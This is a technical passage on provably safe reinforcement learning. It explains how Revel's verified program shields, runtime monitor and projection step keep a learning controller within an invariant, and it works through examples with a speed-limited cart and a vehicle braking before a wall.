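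A network early in training could cause this situation. Suppose the cart is moving at 0.5 m/s and the network proposes to accelerate. The next speed could lie outside φ, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the shield acts, taking the cart to about 0.57 m/s. The monitor then accepts an action only if it brings the cart back to 0.5 m/s or below, which requires braking of at least 0.8 m/s². If the network keeps proposing acceleration, the shield acts again at every step, and on the tenth the cart may exceed 1 m/s. The proof doesn't exclude this, because the guarantee covers only T steps after the state was last in φ. It restarts whenever the state returns to φ, but it runs out if the shield acts for more than T steps in a row without bringing the system back.

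How much this matters for Revel's results depends on T. Training episodes lasted at most 100 steps in most tasks and 200 in the others. If T was at least as long as the episode, the proof covered the whole episode and the gap has no effect on training. If T was shorter, a long series of interventions could have continued past the steps the proof covered. Anderson and colleagues' paper gives no value for T, and the dissertation repeats the qualification without a number. Their code is public, so anyone reusing it should look up T there and compare it with the length of the runs. No fixed T covers a controller that stays in service for months with no set end.

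The gap can be closed if every state that the shield can reach after exactly T steps is back in φ, because the T-step argument can then start again from there and the proof holds for all time. The program 1.2 − v fails this test, because after nine steps the cart may be at 0.99 m/s, far outside [0, 0.5]. Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem with polynomial invariants, whose conditions concern a single step and so hold for any number of steps. Wang and Zhu accept a limited horizon but make it as long as the task. They compute a set of reachable states for every time step using Taylor models (polynomials with an error interval), which track how the variables depend on each other and so spread more slowly than boxes.

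Where neither remedy is available, a log of the longest stretch of consecutive steps the system spent outside φ can at least show whether the gap ever occurred. If this stretch never exceeded T, the proof covered every step the agent took.

### Errors in the inputs

A verifier checks the shield against the five inputs, but it cannot check whether those inputs describe the real world accurately. Different errors in the inputs need different checks.

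The list of unsafe states may be incomplete. Revel's test problems have narrow safety properties. The pendulum must not swing too fast. In "mountain-car", a car rocks back and forth in a valley to climb the hill on the right, and it must not go over the crest on the left. A proof for one of these tasks covers no other hazard. For the cart, someone may have forgotten that people stand behind it and that rolling backwards is dangerous. The invariant [0, 1] happens to exclude negative speeds, but a later shield with the invariant [−1, 1] would also pass verification. This mistake will not show up in data about the cart's motion, because the cart moves exactly as the model predicts. People who know the machine have to look for it by watching simulated runs of the shield and by judging states drawn from all over φ, including states that the shield seldom reaches. Records of past accidents also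 help, since each accident should correspond to a state in the unsafe set. If no state in the model can describe an accident, the model lacks a variable. A collision, for example, depends on position, so no set of speeds can describe it.

S₀ may leave out a state in which a run begins, for instance if a worker releases the cart while it is rolling at 1.1 m/s. An operator can guard against this by measuring the state before each run and starting only if it lies in φ.

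The model may also omit a real disturbance, and the network can then break the speed limit even though the shield alone would have stayed within it. Suppose the floor slopes in one place and adds up to 0.03 m/s per step, but P# allows for only 0.01. The shield would still slow the cart from 1 m/s to at most 0.98. But when the network is driving at 0.9 m/s, the monitor accepts any acceleration up to 0.9 m/s², because the predicted speed is then at most 1 m/s. On the slope, the cart can reach 1.02 m/s.

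Engineers can detect this error by logging every state, action and next state and testing whether the next state lay inside P#. If the cart goes from 0.60 to 0.66 m/s under an acceleration of 0.3 m/s², the model has failed, because P# allows at most 0.64 m/s. The cart is still far below the limit, so the error shows up before any accident. The same test exposes a weak brake or a delay between command and response. Proofs based on the old P# are then unreliable, and training should stop until someone has widened the model and verified the shield again. For the slope, g₀ would pass verification with the wider disturbance, and the only lasting change would be a stricter monitor.

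Wang and Zhu use the same comparison to build a model. They fit equations to recorded transitions and choose an error bound large enough to cover every recorded transition. They claim only that the resulting model is correct with high probability, and the same caveat applies to a handmade P# that has passed the test. If 100,000 independent steps all fall inside P#, the chance that a step falls outside may still be as high as 3 in 100,000 (at 95% confidence), or about three steps in another run of that length. This figure also assumes that future steps resemble past ones, which is not true during training because the network keeps changing and takes the system into new states.

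Sensor errors can pass this test. Suppose the speed sensor always reads 0.02 m/s too low. The readings before and after a step are off by the same amount, so the difference between them is correct and every logged transition lies inside P#. Yet when the sensor shows 0.90, the true speed is 0.92, and an acceleration that the monitor accepts can take the cart to 1.02. Only a comparison with a second, independent instrument reveals a constant offset. Random errors are easier to find because they make successive readings disagree with the model. Once the builder knows that the error is at most 0.02, the monitor can be set to accept an action only if it leads to a next speed in φ from every true speed within 0.02 of the reading. The shield needs no change, because the error shifts its command by at most 0.02 m/s², which widens the range of next speeds from [0.04, 0.96] to [0.038, 0.962].

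## Letting a neural network explore inside the verified program

The verified program, g₀(v) = 0.5 − v, keeps the cart under the 1 m/s limit, but from rest the cart never goes above 0.6 m/s. A neural network could drive it faster, as long as the monitor keeps the cart inside the invariant.

### The monitor and its safety proof

In state s, a neurosymbolic policy (g, φ, f) chooses its action by one test:

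```
if every state in P#(s, f(s)) lies in φ then f(s)
else                                         g(s)
```

Suppose the cart is moving at 0.9 m/s and the network proposes an acceleration of 1 m/s². The next speed is 1 m/s plus or minus 0.01, which could fall outside φ = [0, 1], so the monitor rejects the proposal. The shield's acceleration is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 m/s², which gives a speed between 0.85 and 0.87 m/s. The largest acceleration the monitor accepts at 0.9 m/s is 0.9 m/s², since 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1. At any speed v, it accepts accelerations from 0.1 − 10v to 9.9 − 10v. The network can therefore choose any acceleration between −4.9 and 4.9 m/s² at 0.5 m/s, but must brake by at least 0.1 m/s² at 1 m/s.

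This policy is safe for every possible function f:

1. A run starts in φ, because φ contains every starting state.
2. Suppose the current state s is in φ. If the monitor accepts f(s), all of P#(s, f(s)) lies in φ. If it refuses, the shield acts, and all of P#(s, g(s)) lies in φ because φ is an invariant for g.
3. The real next state is in P#, so it is in φ too. The same argument applies at every later step, and φ contains no unsafe state.

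None of these steps relies on any property of f, so gradient updates need no new proof. The policy would be just as safe if f returned random numbers. The monitor also needs little computation at each step, because it checks one state and one action, while a verifier has to cover every state in φ. When the verifier has proved the shield safe for only T steps, as in Revel's experiments, step 2 is weaker and the policy has the gap described earlier.

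### Lift: starting the network as a copy of the shield

A network with random parameters would be safe behind the monitor, but it would drive badly. The lift step therefore trains the network to imitate the shield before any reinforcement learning. Anderson and colleagues use DAGGER, the algorithm behind VIPER, but they reverse the roles so that the program is the teacher and the network is the student. Each round labels the newly visited states with the shield's actions, g(s), and refits the network. Labeling takes very little compute because g is a short formula. The runs that collect the states involve a half-trained network, so on a physical machine they must also go through the monitor.

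The network does not have to copy the shield exactly. For the cart, a network whose output stays within 0.4 m/s² of the shield's at every speed never triggers the monitor. The margin is smallest at the two ends of the invariant. At 1 m/s, the shield brakes at 0.5 m/s² and the monitor requires braking of at least 0.1 m/s². At rest, the shield accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and the monitor requires acceleration of at least 0.1 m/s². A larger error would cause some interventions but no violations.

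### Update: changing only the network

The update step improves the network by policy gradients while the monitor and shield remain active. If the task rewards fast travel, the network could learn over many updates to keep the cart between 0.98 and 1 m/s, which the shield alone would never do.

A change in f affects both the actions that the network proposes and which of them the monitor refuses. Because the monitor applies a yes-or-no test, a slight change in f can make the policy's action jump, and an ordinary derivative cannot describe a jump. Revel uses the gradient of the network alone, as if there were no shield. This biases the update, and the possible bias grows with the intervention rate.

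### Adding the noise before the check

The monitor has to check the action that the motor will receive, which includes the noise. Suppose the network outputs 0.8 m/s² when the cart is moving at 0.9 m/s. The monitor would accept that, because the next speed is at most 0.99 m/s. If noise then added 0.5 m/s², the cart could reach 1.04 m/s. The right order is to compute the network's output, add the noise, check the sum, and run either exactly that sum or the shield's action.

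The shield's action must not receive noise either. At 1 m/s the shield brakes at 0.5 m/s², and noise of 0.7 would turn this into an acceleration of 0.2. An engineer could instead count the noise as part of the disturbance, but noise of up to 0.5 m/s² would widen the disturbance from 0.01 to 0.06 m/s per step, and g₀ fails verification at that width. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so P# would have to include every speed. Checking after the noise is drawn avoids this problem because the monitor then checks a single known value.

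Anderson and colleagues' definition of safety requires this order, although their paper does not discuss exploration noise. They count a random policy as safe only if every action it could draw is safe, however improbable. Anything else that alters the command, such as software that smooths or rounds it, also belongs either before the monitor or inside P#.

### Storing the proposed or the executed action

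When the shield acts, a single time step involves two actions, and the learning algorithm needs to know which one to learn from. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four kinds of record. For the cart at 0.9 m/s, with a proposal of 1 m/s² and a next speed of 0.86 m/s, they are:

| Kind of record | Stored action | Stored cost |
|---|---|---|
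| Proposed | 1 | the actual cost |
| Proposed with penalty | 1 | the actual cost plus a penalty |
| Executed | −0.4 | the actual cost |
| Both | one record for 1 and one for −0.4 | with a penalty on the record for 1 |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action. The critic is a second network that estimates the long-run result of each action in each state. If it were trained on the proposed action, it would attribute the effect of braking to an acceleration that never happened. However, the proposed action is also a correct record if the learner treats the monitor and shield as part of the environment. For a cart with a monitor attached, asking for 1 m/s² at 0.9 m/s does lead to 0.86 m/s. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that this view leaves the learning algorithm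 unchanged, so any guarantees the algorithm has still apply.

The choice matters most for on-policy algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which learn only from actions that the current network produced. They make a stored action more or less probable depending on how well it turned out. A record of −0.4 distorts this update if the network would almost never have chosen −0.4. Off-policy algorithms, such as TD3 and SAC, train a critic on records from many earlier versions of the network, so an action from the shield is no more unusual than the other records.

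Krasowski and colleagues tested the different records on a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane and must hold its position in random wind. They trained each combination ten times for 200,000 steps. The table gives their results for the three algorithms with continuous actions when a random safe action replaced each unsafe one. Scores closer to zero are better. The percentages are the share of steps in which the safety layer changed the action.

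| Algorithm | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) |

When the training record contained the executed actions, PPO learned almost nothing of its own, and the safety layer handled 86% of the steps. The two off-policy algorithms did about equally well whatever was recorded. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording executed actions only for off-policy learning. Without any safety layer, the same three algorithms scored between −0.86 and −0.90, so the restrictions helped learning on this task.

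Revel replaces an unsafe action with the output of a fixed program, not with a random safe action. Krasowski and colleagues also tested a fixed backup controller, but not with agents that store the executed action, because the controller's output may not be among the choices available to algorithms with discrete actions. So there is no direct measurement for an agent like Revel that stores the actions its shield executed. Anderson and colleagues do not specify which action they stored.

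Unlike the benchmark's safety layer, Revel's shield changes during training. After a change, the record that pairs a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² with a next speed of 0.86 m/s is out of date, because the new shield may turn that proposal into a different acceleration. The record that pairs the executed acceleration of −0.4 m/s² with 0.86 m/s is still correct, since it describes only the cart. PPO discards old records, but an off-policy learner that keeps proposals across a change of shield would learn from false records.

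Several recent methods avoid the dilemma by storing both actions in one record. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the critic on the executed action. To estimate the next step's value for the critic's target, it passes the network's next proposal through the safety filter and evaluates the resulting action. This is necessary because a critic trained on executed actions has no data on the results of unsafe ones, so its estimates of their value are unreliable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also stores both actions, although its learner is PPO. It adds a loss term whose gradient passes through the safety filter and makes later interventions rarer and smaller.

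### Penalising interventions

At 0.9 m/s, proposed accelerations of 1, 2 and 5 m/s² all lead to the same braking and therefore the same cost. A learner trained only on the cost gets no information that 1 m/s² is nearly acceptable and 5 m/s² is far off. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the same problem for any filter that switches to a fixed fallback, because the executed action no longer depends on the network once the filter triggers.

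Markgraf and colleagues analysed this effect for filters that move an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. (Their "action projection" is unrelated to Revel's projection step.) They proved that an accurate critic is flat in the direction leading straight out of the safe set, so it provides no gradient back towards that set. To illustrate this, they ran 50 update steps against such a critic for a quadrotor in one fixed state. The proposed action never entered the safe set, and the corrected action was not the best safe one. They note that errors in a learned critic can weaken the effect.

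When there are several controls, replacing an action with a shield loses more information than correcting it to the nearest safe action. If a vehicle's acceleration is unsafe but its steering is fine, the nearest safe action may keep the steering, so the learner can still find out whether it was good, whereas the shield replaces both. But a shield also gives an agent trained to go fast a stronger incentive to avoid unsafe proposals. At 0.9 m/s, an acceleration of 0.90 takes the cart to about 0.99 m/s, while a proposal of 0.91 is replaced and results in 0.86 m/s. When the network's output is close to the boundary, the noise produces examples on both sides, and the agent can learn that staying below it gives a higher speed. A nearest-action filter would change 0.91 to 0.90, and the agent would lose no speed. This may be one reason why SAC, learning from proposed actions on the quadrotor task,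 needed corrections in 52% of steps with a nearest-action filter and only 17% with the backup controller.

The noise helps only near the boundary. If the network proposes 5 m/s² and the noise is about 0.5, the monitor refuses every attempt and the learner gets no hint of which way to move. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the cost,

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²,

where w sets its strength. With w = 1, proposals of 1, 2 and 5 m/s² cost an extra 1.96, 5.76 and 29.16, so the gradient points back towards the acceptable range. A constant penalty for every intervention is simpler but makes no distinction among refused actions. Krasowski and colleagues used a constant one and still saw an improvement on average. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties proportional to the correction often did better than constant ones, including tests on real quadrotors.

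The runs with a backup controller are the most relevant evidence for Revel. On the quadrotor task, the penalty cut interventions from 17% to 4% of steps for SAC and from 27% to 8% for PPO, while TD3 stayed at 5%. Scores improved for SAC (−0.21 to −0.17) and TD3 (−0.26 to −0.20). PPO's score fell from −0.27 to −0.31, but its results varied by about 0.11 between test episodes, so this difference means little.

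A penalty in the cost must be attached to the proposed action. If the cart's learner attached it to the executed action, −0.4 m/s², it would learn to avoid the braking that kept it safe. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses this point and keeps two sets of records, one of proposed actions with their penalties for training the policy and one of executed actions for learning a model of the environment. The Koopman method adds its penalty to the network's own loss, so the critic's records don't include it.

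The penalty also changes the agent's objective. The cart's fastest safe speed is just under the limit, where noise often triggers the monitor, so a large w would teach the network to drive more slowly than it needs to. Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need careful tuning, and that an agent might exploit the penalty in unintended ways. Because the safety proof doesn't depend on the penalty, a badly chosen w can hurt performance but not safety. An engineer can start with a moderate value and reduce it as interventions become rare.

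*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* instead proposes shifting gradually from the network to safe behaviour as the safety margin shrinks, while reducing the noise. The executed action still depends on the network near the boundary. Revel could use this blend without losing its proof, as long as the monitor checks the blended action before it runs.

### How a weak shield limits exploration

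*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering actions during training need not lower an agent's final performance. This can hold for Revel's monitor only if the invariant includes the states that the best safe policy visits. The invariant depends on the shield, and a weak shield can exclude many of those states.

Consider a vehicle that starts at position 0, travels at 4 m/s and has to stop before a wall at position 10. Its brakes can slow it by 4 m/s², but the first shield, written with caution, brakes at only 1 m/s². Ignoring noise and the length of a time step, a vehicle at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop when it brakes at b. The invariant for the shield is therefore the set of positions x and speeds v with

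x + v²/(2b) ≤ 10.

At 4 m/s, a shield with b = 1 needs 8 metres to stop the vehicle, so the vehicle must be at or before position 2. If the shield braked at 4 m/s², it would need 2 metres, and the vehicle could be as far as position 8. The last column below gives the shortest time in which any network could stop the vehicle at the wall without ever exceeding 4 m/s.

| Shield's braking | Stopping distance | Last position allowed at 4 m/s | Shortest time to the wall |
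|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 8 m | 2 m | 4.5 s |
| 2 m/s² | 4 m | 6 m | 3.5 s |
| 4 m/s² | 2 m | 8 m | 3 s |

Suppose the network has learned to brake at the full 4 m/s². From position 5 at 4 m/s, it could stop the vehicle at position 7. With the weak shield, the monitor still prevents the vehicle from reaching position 5 at that speed, because there is no proof that the network will brake. If it didn't, the shield would take over and the vehicle would hit the wall at about 2.4 m/s. The monitor therefore makes the vehicle slow down from position 2 onwards, and training cannot bring the time below 4.5 seconds.

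The remedy is to update the shield as well as the network. The monitor already accepts hard braking anywhere in the small invariant, since a slower vehicle at nearly the same position is still inside it. The network can therefore try full braking safely before any shield uses it. If Revel's projection step then produces a verified program that brakes at 4 m/s², the invariant grows and the network can explore up to position 8 at full speed. An engineer could have written the stronger shield for this vehicle from the start, but the best safe reaction is harder to guess when there are more state variables. In the trajectories that Anderson and colleagues plotted for their own tasks, agents with a static shield turned or braked earlier than agents whose shield Revel had updated.

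## Turning the trained network back into a verified program

The vehicle that approached the wall could explore further only once its shield braked harder. Revel finds better shields by copying what the network has learned. After a period of gradient updates, projection searches for the verified program closest to the current neurosymbolic policy π = (g, φ, f):

g′ = arg min D(h, π), over all programs h that the verifier can prove safe.

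D, the imitation distance, measures how much the actions of two policies differ. Anderson allows a family of such measures. A common choice is the average of (h(s) − π(s))² over a set of states. The search cannot examine every program, so g′ is only approximately the closest one. Even so, projection takes most of the training time on most tasks.

### A list of linear controllers

A shield in Revel is a list of pairs (g₁, χ₁), …, (gₙ, χₙ). Each gᵢ is a linear formula for the action, and each χᵢ is a condition made of linear inequalities. The program tests the conditions in order and applies the first formula whose condition holds. The region of gᵢ therefore contains the states that satisfy χᵢ and none of the earlier conditions. Projection refines this list as follows:

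1. Choose one region by a heuristic.
2. Cut it in two with a plane. (If speed is the only state variable, the cut is a threshold speed.)
3. Fit a safe linear controller on each side, starting from the region's current controller.
4. Put the two new controllers in place of the old one and measure the imitation distance of the resulting program.
5. Keep this program if its distance is the lowest so far, and return to step 1 for a set number of rounds.
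6. Compute an invariant, φ′, for the best program.

The search starts with the old shield as its best program. If no cut helps, projection returns the old shield, so a failed search hurts performance but not safety.

The cart with the 1 m/s limit shows the effect of a cut. Suppose its trained network accelerates at 1 m/s² up to 0.8 m/s, then reduces the acceleration linearly to −0.2 m/s² at the limit. The straight line closest to this behaviour is a = 1.19 − 0.62v, but it still accelerates the cart at 0.57 m/s² at 1 m/s, which breaks the limit. The closest safe line is a = 1.53 − 1.63v. The table gives the distance from the network for this safe line and for the best safe pair of lines after various cuts, weighting all speeds from 0 to 1 m/s equally.

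| Cut | Squared distance from the network |
|---|---|
| None | 0.161 |
| At 0.2 m/s | 0.107 |
| At 0.5 m/s | 0.035 |
| At 0.8 m/s | 0 |

The cut at 0.8 m/s gives a program that matches the network exactly:

```
if v ≤ 0.8 then a = 1
else          a = 5.8 − 6v
```

The first branch leads to a speed of at most 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91 m/s and the second to a speed between 0.89 and 0.99 m/s, so the interval [0, 1] is still an invariant. A constant acceleration of 1 m/s² would be unsafe over the whole interval, but here it only has to be safe up to 0.8 m/s. Splitting a region therefore loosens the safety constraint on each controller as well as improving the fit.

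Anderson's pseudocode and his explanation of it differ on two points that anyone reimplementing the procedure has to settle. In the pseudocode, every round cuts the shield that entered the projection, not the best program found so far. One projection can therefore add at most one region, and a training run with five projections can add at most five. His explanation describes an iterative refinement, in which the cuts would accumulate. The pseudocode also fits the new controllers to the network alone, whereas in the explanation they imitate the whole neurosymbolic policy. These targets differ wherever the monitor rejects the network's action. If that happens often, imitating the network alone pulls the program towards actions that the agent never took.

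### Fitting a controller inside a verified box

Step 3 is the difficult one, because ordinary imitation could produce an unsafe controller. Revel prevents this by working with boxes of controllers. A linear controller for the cart has the form a = p + qv, so it is a point with two coordinates, p and q. A box gives each coordinate a lower and an upper bound. Safe imitation repeats these steps:

1. Draw a box around the current controller, large enough to contain every controller that one gradient step could reach.
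2. Search the box for an unsafe controller and trim the box to exclude it. Continue until abstract interpretation proves that every controller left in the box is safe.
3. Take a gradient step that lowers the imitation distance.
4. If the step leaves the box, move each parameter that is out of range back to the nearest bound. This is called clipping.
5. Return to step 1 with the new controller.

Each round produces a controller inside a box that the verifier has already approved, so the controller needs no separate proof.

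The gradient in step 3 requires examples of states and actions. Revel collects them with DAGGER, this time with the program as the student and the neurosymbolic policy as the teacher. As in the lift step, runs on a physical machine must go through the monitor, with the old shield as the fallback. Verma and colleagues reduce the number of runs by keeping the states from earlier projections and relabelling them with the current policy's actions.

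### Two steps with the cart

Under the controller a = p + qv, the cart's next speed is

v′ = 0.1p + (1 + 0.1q)v + e,

with a disturbance e between −0.01 and 0.01. This is a straight line in v, so the highest and lowest results occur at the two ends of φ₀ = [0, 1]. From rest, the next speed is at least 0.1p − 0.01, which must not be negative. From 1 m/s, it is at most 1 + 0.1(p + q) + 0.01, which must not exceed 1. The safety conditions are therefore

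p ≥ 0.1 and p + q ≤ −0.1.

Two further conditions, p ≤ 9.9 and p + q ≥ −9.9, keep the cart from jumping past the opposite end of the interval in one step. They don't affect the numbers below.

The first shield, 0.5 − v, is the point (0.5, −1). If a gradient step can change each parameter by at most 0.5, the starting box has p from 0 to 1 and q from −1.5 to −0.5. The search finds the unsafe controller (1, −0.5), which still accelerates at 0.5 m/s² when the cart is at the limit. For simplicity, suppose trimming moves all four sides inwards by the same amount. It can stop when the most dangerous corner, the one with the largest p and q, satisfies p + q ≤ −0.1. With half-width w, this corner is (0.5 + w, −1 + w), so the largest possible half-width is 0.2.

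The network drives faster than the shield, so suppose the gradient step leads to (0.8, −0.95). The box allows p only up to 0.7, so clipping gives (0.7, −0.95). The same calculation around this point gives a half-width of 0.075, so if the next step leads to (0.85, −0.9), clipping gives (0.775, −0.9). The last column of the table gives −p/q, the speed at which each controller stops accelerating.

| Controller (p, q) | Half-width of its box | Gradient step leads to | After clipping | Settling speed |
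|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1) | 0.2 | (0.8, −0.95) | (0.7, −0.95) | 0.5 m/s |
| (0.7, −0.95) | 0.075 | (0.85, −0.9) | (0.775, −0.9) | 0.74 m/s |
| (0.775, −0.9) | 0.0125 | | | 0.86 m/s |

With disturbances, the new shield keeps the cart between 0.75 and 0.97 m/s in the long run, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 m/s for the old one. Its interventions also slow the cart less. When the monitor rejects an action at 0.9 m/s, the old shield slows the cart to about 0.86 m/s, while the new one keeps it at almost 0.9 m/s.

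The second clip prevented an unsafe controller. At 1 m/s, (0.85, −0.9) brakes at only 0.05 m/s², which slows the cart by 0.005 m/s per step, while a disturbance can add 0.01 m/s. The first clip was unnecessary, because (0.8, −0.95) satisfies both safety conditions. That point lay outside the box only because the box had equal sides. A box with p from 0.1 to 0.8 and q from −1.5 to −0.9 is also safe and would have contained the whole step. How the algorithm trims therefore affects how fast it can learn.

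These half-widths come from exact algebra, and a verifier that uses intervals proves slightly smaller ones. It treats p and q as two more quantities with known bounds, and it splits the range of speeds into pieces to tighten the results. For the first box, it proves a half-width of 0.085 with four pieces, 0.157 with ten and 0.195 with a hundred. Spending more computing time on each proof therefore allows larger boxes, which allow longer gradient steps.

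### Why Revel proves small boxes along the way

If the verifier computed the set of all safe controllers once, before imitation began, no later step would need a new proof. For the cart this is easy, since the set is a region of the (p, q) plane bounded by four straight lines. It becomes much harder when a proof follows the cart for several steps. After two steps, the speed without disturbances is

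(1 + 0.1q)²v + 0.1p(2 + 0.1q),

and every further step raises the power of q by one. The boundary of the safe set is then curved, and a proof over T steps has to handle polynomials of degree T.

Covering the safe set with boxes also takes much more computation as the number of parameters grows. A system with four state variables and one action has five parameters per linear controller. If the verifier divided each parameter's range into ten parts, it would have to check 100,000 boxes for a single region of the shield. Safe imitation checks one box per gradient step, plus any further checks that trimming requires. Anderson describes the result as a "thin tube" of verified policies around the path of gradient descent. Where the box is at least as large as the gradient step, clipping changes nothing, and imitation proceeds as it would without a safety requirement.

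Using a single large box takes little compute but is restrictive. The second branch of the program above, 5.8 − 6v, corresponds to the point (5.8, −6). Both this point and the starting point (0.5, −1) are safe on the region from 0.8 to 1 m/s. Any box that contains them both also contains (5.8, −1), which would accelerate the cart at 4.8 m/s² when it is already at the speed limit. No verified box can therefore contain both points, but a sequence of small boxes can lead from one to the other.

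Recent methods for neural networks work within this restriction. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2025) describes how to certify a region of parameters where every version of a machine learning model meets a specification. Finding the largest such region exactly is intractable, so the method uses boxes or zonotopes, which are box-like shapes with slanted sides. It then moves every update back into the certified region. A long, thin zonotope parallel to the line p + q = −0.1 would suit the cart much better than an upright box.

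Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning. They start with a network that is safe on one task and compute the certified box of greatest volume centred on its parameters. They then clip every update to that box while the network learns a second task. For the cart's first shield, the largest such box has half-width 0.2. The highest settling speed inside it is 0.875 m/s, at the corner (0.7, −0.8). With boxes that move, the cart could approach 0.99 m/s.

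They tested the method on small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to cross a grid of 16 squares without falling into a hole. After training on a new arrangement of holes without the box, the network chose a safe action in only 88% of the squares that were next to a hole in the old arrangement. With the box, it chose a safe action in all of them and still solved the new arrangement every time. On a grid of 64 squares, the box slightly reduced performance on the new task. Anisimov and colleagues point out that the box is not guaranteed to contain a good policy, and that interval bounds become looser as networks become deeper. Their proof covers only the old task and assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. It therefore does not protect an agent that explores at random, and could not replace the monitor in Revel.

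### When the program cannot match the network

The network may have learned something that a few linear formulas cannot express. Zhu and colleagues point out that a safety proof for the program therefore does not carry over to the network. In Revel, the mismatch also reduces performance. Lift starts the next network as a copy of the new shield, so whatever the program failed to capture has to be learned again.

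For example, when the vehicle approaches a wall at position 10, a network that brakes at 4 m/s² as late as possible starts braking when x + v²/8 reaches 10. This boundary is a curve, but a shield can only switch between controllers along straight lines. A single line that is safe for every speed up to 4 m/s has to run from position 8 at 4 m/s to position 10 at rest. At 2 m/s, the program would then brake at position 9, whereas the network would brake at 9.5. Using two lines that meet at 2 m/s reduces the largest gap from 0.5 to 0.125 metres, and each further doubling of the number of lines cuts it to a quarter. More lines therefore let the shield approximate the network more closely, but each one adds a region and more work for the verifier.

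When this failure occurs, the logs show an imitation distance that stays high at the end of projection even though clipping was rare. The task cost also jumps each time the shield is replaced, then falls as the new network relearns what the old one had learned. If allowing more regions doesn't help, the engineer can permit a richer kind of program, such as one with quadratic conditions, as long as the verifier can handle it. The engineer can also keep the trained network and replace only the shield and invariant. The safety proof still applies because it holds for any network, but this option departs from the loop that Anderson and colleagues analysed.

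### When the box shrinks to nothing

In the cart example, the half-width fell from 0.2 to 0.075 and then to 0.0125. A safe box centred on a controller with p + q = −0.1 has no width, so imitation stops there, possibly too early. For example, the program could safely move from (0.7, −0.8) to (0.8, −0.9) and settle at a higher speed, but any axis-aligned box that contains both points also contains the unsafe controller (0.8, −0.8).

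A log should record the width of each box, the share of gradient steps that the algorithm clipped, and the size of the gradient. If the boxes are tiny and the algorithm clips nearly every step while the gradient is still large, the safety proof is limiting how closely the program can imitate the network. If the gradient is also small, imitation has converged.

The next step is to check whether the limit is real. If the search for unsafe controllers during trimming returns a definite example, such as a controller that takes the cart to 1.005 m/s, the program is close to the edge of the safe set. Lopsided boxes help because the current controller can be at the edge of the box instead of its centre. For example, the box with p from 0.5 to 0.7 and q from −1 to −0.8 is safe and has the current controller, (0.7, −0.8), at a corner. With this box, the algorithm can first lower q to −0.9, then raise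 p to 0.8 in the next round.

If the search finds no unsafe controller but abstract interpretation still rejects the box, the bounds are probably too loose. Dividing the states into smaller pieces may then widen the box. The same remedy applies when the first box is empty, meaning the verifier cannot prove even the old controller safe on its region with these bounds. This can happen if someone proved that controller safe by hand or with a more precise tool.

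### When the cuts fall in the wrong place

Even if a program class is rich enough, the heuristic may never find the right cut. In the cart example, a cut at 0.8 m/s removed the whole distance, while a cut at 0.2 m/s removed only a third of it. The difference is larger when the examples come from actual runs. From rest, the network reaches 0.8 m/s after eight steps and spends the remaining 92 steps of a 100-step episode above that speed. A cut at 0.2 m/s would separate only the first three steps from the other 97.

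The log should contain the distance before and after every attempted cut, including rejected ones. Poor cuts show up as a series of attempts that barely lower the distance, and they leave signs in the program, such as neighbouring regions with almost identical formulas or regions that no run enters. A program class that is too simple produces similar signs, but plotting the imitation error against the state helps tell the two problems apart. If the error jumps at one speed, as it would at 0.8 m/s here, a cut is missing there. If the error is spread evenly along a curve, the class needs more regions or a different kind of condition.

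The engineer can then choose the region with the largest total error and try several cuts through the states where the error changes most. Each cut needs two rounds of safe imitation, so the algorithm can save time by first fitting ordinary linear formulas without a safety proof, then running safe imitation only on the most promising cuts. Skipping the proof is safe as long as these formulas never control the machine.

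### Replacing the shield during a run

A correct new shield can still cause an accident if it takes over in a state outside its invariant, φ′. This invariant contains every starting state, but it need not contain all of the old invariant, because projection minimizes only the imitation distance. The new shield may therefore have no safety proof for a state that was safe under the old one.

Suppose the vehicle's shield brakes at 4 m/s², and the task cost penalizes sharp stops. The network learns to brake gently, and projection produces a shield that brakes at 2 m/s². Its invariant is x + v²/4 ≤ 10, which includes the starting state at position 0 and 4 m/s. If the new shield takes over when the vehicle is at position 7 and travelling at 4 m/s, the old shield could have stopped it at position 9. The new one needs 4 metres to stop, so the vehicle hits the wall at 2 m/s.

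Three rules prevent this:

- Replace the shield and the invariant together, between two time steps. An old invariant with a new shield would let the network enter states that the new shield cannot handle.
- If training runs in episodes, wait for the next one to begin. Every starting state lies in φ′, so the new proof applies from the first step.
- If the system never restarts, wait until the current state lies in φ′, and let the old shield and monitor continue until then.

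Waiting does little harm in Revel's experiments, where an episode lasts at most 100 or 200 steps. In a system that never restarts, the state might stay outside φ′ for a long time. The engineer can then use both shields, with the new one acting in φ′ and the old one in the rest of φ. From a state in φ′, the new shield keeps the system in φ′, and from any other state in φ, the old shield keeps it in φ. The union of the two sets is therefore an invariant for the combined program, and the monitor can accept any action that keeps every possible next state in the union. Zhu and colleagues used the same principle to build their programs for different starting regions. However, the list of shields grows with each projection unless someone removes the ones that are no longer needed.

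This argument requires invariants that hold for any number of steps. When the proofs cover only T steps from a state in φ or φ′, the combined program can leave φ while the old shield acts, so the union is no longer closed. Waiting until the state lies in φ′ is still sound, and the new proof then covers the next T steps.

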